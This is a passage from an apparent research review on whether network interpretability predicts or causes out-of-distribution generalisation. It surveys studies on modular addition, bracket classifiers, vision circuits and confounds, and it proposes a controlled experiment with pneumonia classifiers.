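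In a smaller case, 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each unit is a turn of 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. They add up to 462.9°, which is a full circle plus 102.9°, the angle for 2. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, the answers 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the rest score below zero.

With 113 numbers, a single circle separates neighbouring answers poorly. For k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and the answers next to it 0.998. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and its neighbours get about −2. Deleting any of these five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, whereas deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

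Knowing the mechanism allowed the team to track it during training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when only those five are removed from the output.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
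| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network increasingly relied on the circular algorithm even for pairs it had memorised. This did not show in the test loss until weight decay had removed the memorised answers, thousands of passes later.

Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, so they made this forecast only in hindsight. They also say they can't predict when the jump will come. The test pairs were in-distribution, since they came from the same table of sums as the training pairs. A measure built for one mechanism also may not suit a network that produces the same behaviour in another way. For example, *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites earlier work in which transformers learned modular addition by one of two algorithms,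 nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza".

### Turning a mechanism into a proof

A good enough account of a mechanism can also support a proof of how accurate the network is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. These networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. In the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 therefore gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention and has the most influence on the output.

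Each proof uses a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. The program must assume that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover lowers accuracy as much as possible.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Uses part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
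| Uses the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues show that if a network of this design gets these simple cases right, it must also get a longer list of related cases right. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The shortest proof in the table cuts the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points, because it relies on simplifications that are not quite true of the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the simplification better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations.

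Unlike the Occam bound, this method is not tied to the training distribution. Gross and colleagues say that it extends easily to other input distributions, but someone has to specify the distribution mathematically, which nobody can do for the X-rays of an unknown hospital. Larger networks pose another problem, which already appeared in a network with one layer. When the team simplified several of its weight matrices separately, the actual error was small, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless.

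### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested OOD prediction directly. They trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data:

- **Counting:** a string is true if it has equally many opening and closing brackets.
- **Nesting:** a string is true if, in addition, no closing bracket comes before the opening bracket it closes.

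Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, like "(())", or neither, like "(()". The 1,000 out-of-distribution strings satisfied only the counting rule, like "())(", so a network should accept all of them if it counts and reject them all if it checks nesting.

The networks had one to three layers and varied in width, weight decay and random seed. All reached at least 99% accuracy on ID data, but they behaved very differently on the OOD strings. Sixty-six accepted every string, 28 rejected at least 90%, and only three rejected all of them. Another 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. These 18 could not have used that rule on ID data, where it misclassifies half of the false strings.

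To predict these differences, Li and colleagues looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that each have their own attention weights. The network classifies a string at a marker placed after the last bracket, so they examined where each head attends from that marker. In "())(", the running count of opening minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the negative count at the third position violates nesting. A head can separate this position from the others by giving it more weight, as in 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, or less, as in 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. The team called a head hierarchical if it separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the ID strings that contained both.

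Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the OOD strings. Of all the networks that rejected most of them, 68% had such a head. The 96% is weaker evidence than it looks, because some training settings almost always produced nesting anyway. A fairer test is whether the heads predict behaviour better than the settings do. The table gives the AUC for identifying which held-out networks follow the nesting rule.

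| Predictor | Held-out networks chosen at random | Held-out networks with new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks had already been tested on OOD data, the training settings were the best predictor, partly because one-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. The internals were more useful for new combinations of depth and weight decay, for which the settings predicted little better than chance.

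Li and colleagues found a weaker version of the same result in 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network might move the main auxiliary verb, "does", to the front, or the first auxiliary, "doesn't". In the training sentences, the main auxiliary was always the first one. On in-distribution sentences, 59 networks had a head that attended to the main auxiliary, and 76% of those networks usually moved the main auxiliary in out-of-distribution sentences. The reported figures imply that 40% of the other 20 networks did too.

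### Patterns that predict a rule without producing it

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, removing their attention patterns should weaken it. Li and colleagues tested this in the bracket networks by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with heads that always attend more to violations then followed the nesting rule less. Networks with heads that attend to violations only when the string ends on one followed it more closely, so these heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence helped predict that a network would follow it. In the question task, removing the relevant patterns changed OOD performance by less than one percentage point.

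The evidence for suppression comes from sorting heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. When the team instead sorted them by their behaviour on ID strings, as in the prediction test, removing the patterns tended to reduce nesting for both types of head. The two ways of sorting can disagree because a head may behave differently on ID and OOD strings. Of the heads that suppressed violations or attended to them depending on how an ID string ended, a quarter consistently favoured violations on OOD strings.

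Removing the patterns lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on OOD accuracy. Across networks, the two effects had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on ID data but fail on OOD data.

This matters for causal explanations because the usual test of faithfulness is to remove something and see whether the output changes, and the result may hold only for the data used in the test. A part that seems unnecessary on ID data may be essential on OOD data, and a part that improves performance on one may reduce it on the other.

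A pattern that plays no causal role can still help predict a network's behaviour. Red hair, for example, is associated with a different response to painkillers but doesn't cause it. But examining a network doesn't show which patterns predict which behaviours. Li and colleagues could check their predictions because they had hundreds of networks and knew how each one behaved on OOD data. Someone with a single large model has no such set of networks to learn from.

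### Whether a language model's answer is correct

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether individual answers are correct, rather than which rule a whole network follows. The tasks include manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. Its two methods both start from internal variables that play a known causal role in a task. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model computes those variables for a given prompt, and value probing predicts correctness from the variables' values.

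Suppose a model answers questions about a city's currency by first identifying the country. If the part of the model that normally represents the country doesn't do so for a new prompt, the answer is probably wrong, even if the model assigns it a high probability.

Both methods had a high AUC on in-distribution data, and on out-of-distribution data they beat methods that use internal features without regard to their causal role. This is compatible with the bracket experiments. Li and colleagues show that a feature can predict a behaviour without supporting it, while Huang and colleagues show that causal features tend to be more dependable when the data change. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) examines whether a model applies the same internal process, or circuit, to different inputs. This related signal helped to predict aspects of generalisation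 in three case studies.

### Circuits in vision networks

In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe an image classifier's circuit by how much each connection between the network's components affects its output, and derive two measures from it. To choose between networks before deployment, they use Dependency Depth Bias, which compares how much a network relies on its deep and shallow layers. To monitor a network after deployment, they use Circuit Shift Score, which measures how much its circuit changes between in-distribution data and new data. One version of this score ranks the connections by importance on each dataset and compares the rankings.

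Peng and colleagues tested the first measure on vision transformers with five kinds of pretraining and with none. The shifts were between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches (the PACS dataset), between hospitals, and between wildlife camera locations. They tested the second measure on PACS, hospital slides, satellite images and ImageNet. They compared the measures with alternatives including the network's confidence and, for the first measure, its in-distribution accuracy. They report that their measures correlated better with performance than existing ones, by an average of 13.4% before deployment and 34.1% after.

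Dependency Depth Bias has a smaller advantage over ID accuracy before deployment if the aim is only to pick the best network. Across the 12 PACS tasks in *Inside-Out*, one version of it had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.88 for ID accuracy. Its lead was larger in explaining the size of the differences between networks, with an R² of 0.86 compared with 0.77. Pretraining may also account for much of both correlations. Networks without it averaged 20% OOD accuracy on PACS, compared with about 70% for those pretrained with CLIP, so a measure could predict OOD accuracy well just by detecting pretraining.

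Both measures also need unlabelled images from the new setting, according to a comparison by Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*. Their own Circuit Alignment Score uses only the training domains. It extracts a circuit for each class in each domain, and then computes:

score = average similarity of same-class circuits − average similarity of different-class circuits

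Suppose the circuits for "dog" in photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.8, those for "horse" have 0.7, and the two comparisons between dogs and horses give 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the average similarity within classes minus the average between classes, or 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. It falls if the network uses different circuits for dogs in photographs and paintings, or similar circuits for dogs and horses.

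Across 48 networks on PACS, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a held-out domain, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on the training domains. On two larger datasets, the score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 for training-domain accuracy. These results are better than those Ying and colleagues got by adding measures of "right reasons" to in-distribution accuracy. But the networks differed in design and training method, and those with ordinary training clustered at the bottom on both the score and out-of-distribution accuracy, so the score may partly reflect how a network was trained. The low accuracy of the networks with ordinary training is surprising, since ordinary training is a strong baseline in other comparisons.

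Banerjee and colleagues also prove that ranking networks by their score recovers the true OOD ranking as the number of sampled domains grows. The proof assumes that networks with higher OOD accuracy have higher average scores. A sceptic would mostly question this assumption, which Banerjee and colleagues support with their experiments but do not prove.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

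People usually understand a network's internals by simplifying them, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activity varies most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such simplified versions still match the original network on out-of-distribution data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, then simplified the attention in the second layer.

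Reducing the activity that determines attention to four dimensions produced a simplified model that made nearly the same predictions as the original network on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was almost always right but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

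Another simplification, which made the network attend only to the position with the highest attention, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues also found mismatches between larger models trained to complete Java code and their simplified versions when tested on other programming languages.

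A summary of a network's internals can predict every output on ID data yet fail on OOD data. Suppose a toy network takes a shortcut feature x₁ and a core feature x₂, each +1 or −1, and stores them as h₁ = 10x₁ and h₂ = x₂. Its output is the sign of h₁ + 20h₂ = 10x₁ + 20x₂, which always matches the core feature. When the two features vary independently, h₁ accounts for 99% of the variance, so a one-dimensional summary would keep h₁ and drop h₂. If the features always agree in ID data but always disagree in OOD data, the sign of h₁ predicts every ID output correctly and every OOD output incorrectly. The summary also wrongly suggests that the network relies on the shortcut.

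*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network simplified to only the main directions of its activity. With two directions, the simplified network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but it identified a hard one no better than chance until it had at least four.

Sparse autoencoder features can have a similar problem. Lee and colleagues cite one linked to refusing requests that was found in chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text. One response is to look for explanations that survive a change of data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) leaves out components whose place in a circuit is unstable. When circuits were extracted again from shifted versions of ImageNet classes, its circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than those found by standard methods did with theirs. The exception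 was ImageNet-O, a set of anomalous images, on which results varied widely for both approaches.

### Predicting generalisation and causing it

These experiments support the claim that a network's internals can predict how it will generalise. They don't test whether readable internals cause a network to generalise, because none of them made a network more readable and then measured the effect on OOD data.

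The modular addition network did not generalise without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Weight decay removed the memorised answers, which were spread across many frequencies, and left an algorithm that used five. This made the network both easier to interpret and better at new sums. Interpretability and generalisation could therefore be correlated across networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, even if neither affected the other.

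Predicting a network's behaviour may not require internals that people can interpret. In the bracket experiments, five simple statistics, such as the largest attention weight, were slightly better predictors than the hierarchical heads, although none of them measures nesting. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) proposes a similar approach for larger networks, using overall measurements of a network as doctors use biomarkers, without first working out the mechanism.

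A readable mechanism still has one practical advantage in that it can suggest where to look for failures. If a head tracks violations of nesting, a developer has a reason to test strings like "())(", whereas an unusually large attention weight may warn of trouble without indicating which inputs will cause it.

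## Confounds and the design of a fair test

Choices other than weight decay can also affect both explainability and generalisation, so a correlation between explainability and OOD performance is weak evidence that one causes the other. Experiments that change the explanation directly avoid part of this problem, but they have confounds of their own.

### Four common causes

The claim under test is that greater explainability causes a network to perform better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Training data, pretraining, architecture and human annotation each affect both explainability and OOD performance.

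A shortcut in the training data can make a network's saliency maps less plausible and also lower its OOD accuracy. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks in which the core feature always gives the right label, and found that classifiers used the shortcut even though they didn't need it. For linear classifiers, they traced this to two imbalances that the shortcut creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical, and showed that the classifiers ignore the shortcut when neither is present. Rebalancing the data could therefore improve both maps and accuracy, even if neither affects the other.

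Pretraining can have a similar effect. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks differed only in their random seeds, and their inputs identified each city only by a string of characters. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the networks to calculate angles, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested them on examples that combined cities from both groups. The final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the combined examples ranged from 7% to 50%.

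The difference came largely from how the networks represented the cities internally. In a separate version of the experiment, adding each city's true coordinates to the internal activity raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while adding shuffled coordinates made no difference. Copying a good network's internal activity into two poor ones raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%, but copying its outputs did not help. This is strong evidence that an internal structure can cause generalisation. A researcher can plot this structure as a map, but its benefit to the network doesn't depend on anyone doing so.

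Architecture is another confound, since the restriction that makes an additive model readable may also help it generalise to new combinations of inputs. Training on human annotations teaches a network which evidence to use, and researchers often score its explanations against the same annotations.

### A correlation that disappears within groups

The numbers in this example are invented. Four networks had narrow pretraining and four had broad pretraining.

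| Narrow: explanation score | Narrow: OOD accuracy | Broad: explanation score | Broad: OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 60 | 70% |
| 20 | 60% | 60 | 80% |
| 30 | 50% | 70 | 70% |
| 30 | 60% | 70 | 80% |

Across all eight networks, the correlation between explanation score and out-of-distribution accuracy is 0.87, and a fitted line rises by 4.7 points of accuracy for every 10 points of explanation score. Among networks with the same pretraining, however, the correlation is zero, so a developer who improved the explanations without changing the pretraining should expect no gain in that accuracy.

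Comparing networks within groups could hide a genuine effect, because the explanation scores here vary by only 10 points within each group and real results are noisy. It is better to start from the same pretrained network and change the explanation deliberately.

### In-distribution accuracy

Networks with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the two for more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line*. They transformed each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the models then lay almost on a straight line. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, ID accuracy accounted for 99.7% of the variance in OOD accuracy. Training for longer or on more data moved models along the same line.

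Explanation-guided training could therefore raise OOD accuracy just by making a network more accurate overall. Suppose the line is Φ⁻¹(OOD) = 0.7 · Φ⁻¹(ID), and ordinary training scores 90% on ID data and 81.5% on OOD data, while a guided network scores 95% and 88%. The guided network's OOD gain is 6.5 points, but the line predicts 6.0 of them from ID accuracy alone, which leaves only half a point to explain some other way.

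Comparing only networks with equal ID accuracy would be a mistake, though. In the earlier two-feature example, the gradient penalty raised OOD accuracy only by lowering ID accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that real data can also require this trade-off. A fair study should report both accuracies and the distance from the line.

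Sometimes ID and OOD accuracy do not follow a clear line. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on tissue slides from a new hospital. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues compared several possible predictors of OOD accuracy, including ID accuracy and the size of a network's gradients, and found none consistently the best.

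A strong correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 classifiers to detect abnormal chest X-rays. On 71,433 scans from a new source, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those scans, the correlation was −0.60, so classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse on the subset. They found the subset by searching for a negative correlation, but the correlation was also negative for classifiers that the search had not used, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. Average accuracy could therefore miss much of the benefit of removing a shortcut, which is a reason to report results for groups of patients as well.

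### Equally accurate runs that behave differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on in-distribution (ID) data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training.

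Language models can vary even more between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on natural language inference, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. In-distribution accuracy was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. But when the task was to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

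A comparison of one guided network with one ordinary network may therefore measure only luck. If OOD accuracy has a standard deviation of s across seeds, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of:

s · √(2/n)

If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each version of the model is trained with three seeds, the standard error of the difference between the two means is 4.1 points. A real gain of 3 points would be indistinguishable from chance variation. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about 44 seeds per version. Reporting the sampling error of the test set doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, that variation was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark.

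Varying only the fine-tuning seed may not be enough. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained networks 14 times each, the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuning on insecure computer code made some pretraining checkpoints of a language model more misaligned and others slightly safer. The result of an experiment on training with reasons could also depend on the checkpoint it starts from.

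### Choosing settings with the answers in view

Explanation-guided training has at least one more setting than ordinary training, the weight λ of the explanation loss. If researchers choose λ by accuracy on the shifted test set, they give the guided method extra chances to succeed. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 9 points above the mean, even if λ has no effect.

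*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. It introduces DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three such rules. When carefully implemented, ordinary training matched the state of the art across the datasets. Some favourable results described earlier, including those of Viviano et al. and Dembinsky et al., came from settings tuned on shifted data.

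One remedy is to tune only on ID data, but this can favour the shortcut, as in the two-feature example, and Teney and colleagues warn that it can miss the best OOD models. A compromise is to fix λ in advance with a rule that uses no OOD data, such as Ross and colleagues' rule of balancing the two losses. Researchers can still report the best λ in hindsight if they label it as an upper limit and tune ordinary training just as thoroughly.

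Pretrained weights can also leak information about the test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed's protocol for not dealing with them explicitly. If the pretraining data include sketches, a test on sketches no longer measures performance on an unseen style. Starting every version from the same weights makes the comparison fairer, but every version will still have learned from sketches before the test.

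### Extra information and convenient tests

Human annotations also give a guided network information that an ordinary one lacks. Replacing the human annotations with random ones can show whether this information matters, as it did in visual question answering. Another control is to give the ordinary network the same information in a different form, such as images with the irrelevant areas removed.

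A fair test should also give both methods the same annotation time. At the speeds that Joshi and colleagues measured, highlighting 1,000 reviews takes as long as labelling about 780 new ones, so ordinary training should get those extra labels. It should also get the same computing time, since a penalty on gradients adds computation to each training step.

A test can also favour the annotations. If a mask excludes the corners of an image and the test changes only the corners, success shows that the mask worked against a problem its author expected. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note a similar pattern in robustness research, where one of the few ways to do better on shifted data than accuracy on ordinary data would predict is to train on images altered to mimic the test. Ideally, the people who draw the masks would not know how the test data will differ, and at least one test would involve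 a shortcut inside the area the mask keeps, such as a colour cast on the object itself.

The opposite problem is a test in which the shortcut doesn't shift in a way that hurts networks relying on it. Such a network can then do well, and a method that removes the shortcut scores no better for doing so. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* reports that many popular benchmarks have this problem.

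One shift is therefore not enough. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models on one of two inference datasets and tested them on seven others. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one of the unfamiliar datasets and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%. To remove the influence of ID accuracy, they predicted each OOD score from the ID score during fine-tuning and kept the remainder:

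remainder = OOD score − predicted OOD score

They then correlated the remainders for each pair of test sets. The correlation for the same pair could be positive in one model and negative in another, so doing better than expected on one shift did not reliably predict doing better than expected on another.

### Whether the explanation score means anything

A study also needs a valid measure of the explanation. One basic check, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, is to randomise a trained network's weights and recompute the saliency map. If the map hardly changes, it can't describe what the network learned. For example, an attribution method that mostly traces outlines would mark the edges of the lungs on X-rays for both the trained and the randomised network, and both networks would get the same plausibility score.

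Tests that erase parts of the input have a different weakness. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that an image with parts greyed out is itself out-of-distribution. The network's output may change because the image looks strange, not because the missing part was important. The network may also be confident for no good reason. The paper cites a classifier of handwritten digits that was 91% confident about an image of random noise.

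Their remedy multiplies the network's predicted probability by a familiarity score s:

adjusted score = p(class | altered image) · s

The score s is 1 if the altered image is at least as familiar as the original, and 0 if it is no more familiar than a completely grey one. The network's confidence is multiplied by s, so 90% confidence about an altered image with s = 0.2 becomes an adjusted score of 18%. Qiu and colleagues apply the same correction to the usual measure of faithfulness. But the correction relies on another trained model to measure familiarity, and that model can also be wrong.

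This weakness could bias comparisons between ordinary training and methods that train on masked images, such as VisFIS. Only networks trained by these methods have seen masked images, so the two kinds of network may get different faithfulness scores even if their explanations are equally good. One solution is to train a copy of every network briefly on randomly masked images before scoring it. Another is to swap in realistic content instead of a mask, as DeGrave and colleagues did with left-right markers.

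### A proposed experiment

Take the pneumonia classifier that used a metal token to recognise the hospital. Radiologists outline the relevant areas without knowing which shifts the test will include. The experiment then trains five versions from the same pretrained networks:

| Version | Annotations | How training uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None, but extra labelled scans for the same cost | – |
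| Guided | Real outlines | Penalty on the saliency map |
| Guided control | Random outlines | Penalty on the saliency map |
| Masked | Real outlines | Extra scans with everything outside the outline removed |
| Masked control | Random outlines | Extra scans with everything outside the outline removed |

The random outlines should have the same sizes and shapes as the real ones, and should change on every pass through the data so that the network can't learn a fixed error. All versions should get the same computing time and the same number of tuning attempts, and the researchers should decide how to choose settings before they see any out-of-distribution results.

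The tests should include new scans with no shift, scans where the link between token and disease reverses, scans with an unfamiliar token, scans with a shortcut inside the lungs, and scans from a hospital not involved in the design. Ten pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds each would give 50 networks per version, or 250 in total. Those 50 would provide less information than 50 independent runs because each group of five shares its pretraining, but comparing versions that start from the same pretrained network removes some of the noise. For text, Yang and Park's experiments used two existing language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, each available with several different pretraining seeds.

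The main result is a difference between differences in OOD accuracy:

benefit of guiding the explanation = (guided − guided control) − (masked − masked control)

Suppose the guided version scores 70% and its control 62%, while the masked version scores 71% and its control 63%. The real outlines add 8 points in both cases, so the benefit is zero. If the guided version scored 76% instead, the outlines would add 14 points there, and the benefit would be 6 points.

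Even those 6 points might only mean that the penalty made better use of the outlines. The researchers should therefore measure reliance on the token by swapping tokens between ID scans and recording how much the predictions change. They should also score the explanations with attribution methods not used in training, because a network can satisfy the penalty without changing the evidence it uses. They could also adjust the strength of guiding and masking until both versions rely equally on the token. Any advantage the guided version still had could not come from using the token less.

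It would also help to know which part of the network improved. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, by Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, splits OOD error into four parts by refitting the final layer on different data. Suppose a network's error is 5% at its training hospitals and 30% at a new one. Refitting the final layer lowers the error at the new hospital to 8% if it uses only that hospital's data, and to 12% if it uses data from all the hospitals. The four parts are then the original 5 points and the successive gaps of 3, 4 and 18 points. The largest part, 18 points, arises because the original final layer makes poor use of features that are good enough. If guidance mainly reduces this part, it has changed which features the network uses, rather than which ones it can detect.

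### How to read the results

| Result on OOD data | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Real and random outlines help equally | The gain is a regularisation effect |
| Real outlines help more than random ones, but guiding and masking work equally well | The information helps, and putting it into the explanation adds nothing |
| Guiding beats masking, and reliance on the token falls further | Guiding is a better way to change the evidence the network uses |
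| Guiding still beats masking when reliance on the token is equal, on several shifts, and unguided methods confirm that the explanations improved | Explainability itself probably helps |
| The guided map improves, but unguided methods and token swaps show no change | Any gain did not come from a better explanation |
| Guiding helps only when the token changes | The annotations suited the test |

A result of no difference is informative only if it is precise. If the 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from −0.5 to 0.5 points, guiding the explanation has little benefit in this setting. An interval from −6 to 6 points would leave the question open.

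The same design works for language models, with written reasons in place of outlines and irrelevant sentences as the control, as in the experiment on boxed answers. Networks that are interpretable by design need a different control, a matching network whose units are not interpretable. For a concept bottleneck, researchers can build this control by replacing the concept labels c with mixtures Rc, where R is a random rotation. The control network receives the same information and has a bottleneck of the same size, but none of its units corresponds to a named concept.

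If the final layer is linear, it can exactly undo a rotation R of the concept vector c by rotating its weights w, since w·c = (Rw)·(Rc). A bottleneck with readable units and a rotated copy with unreadable ones can therefore make identical predictions on every input, so naming the units can't by itself improve generalisation. Any difference between the two after training would have to come from how readable units affect learning, or from people using the names, for example to correct a wrong concept.
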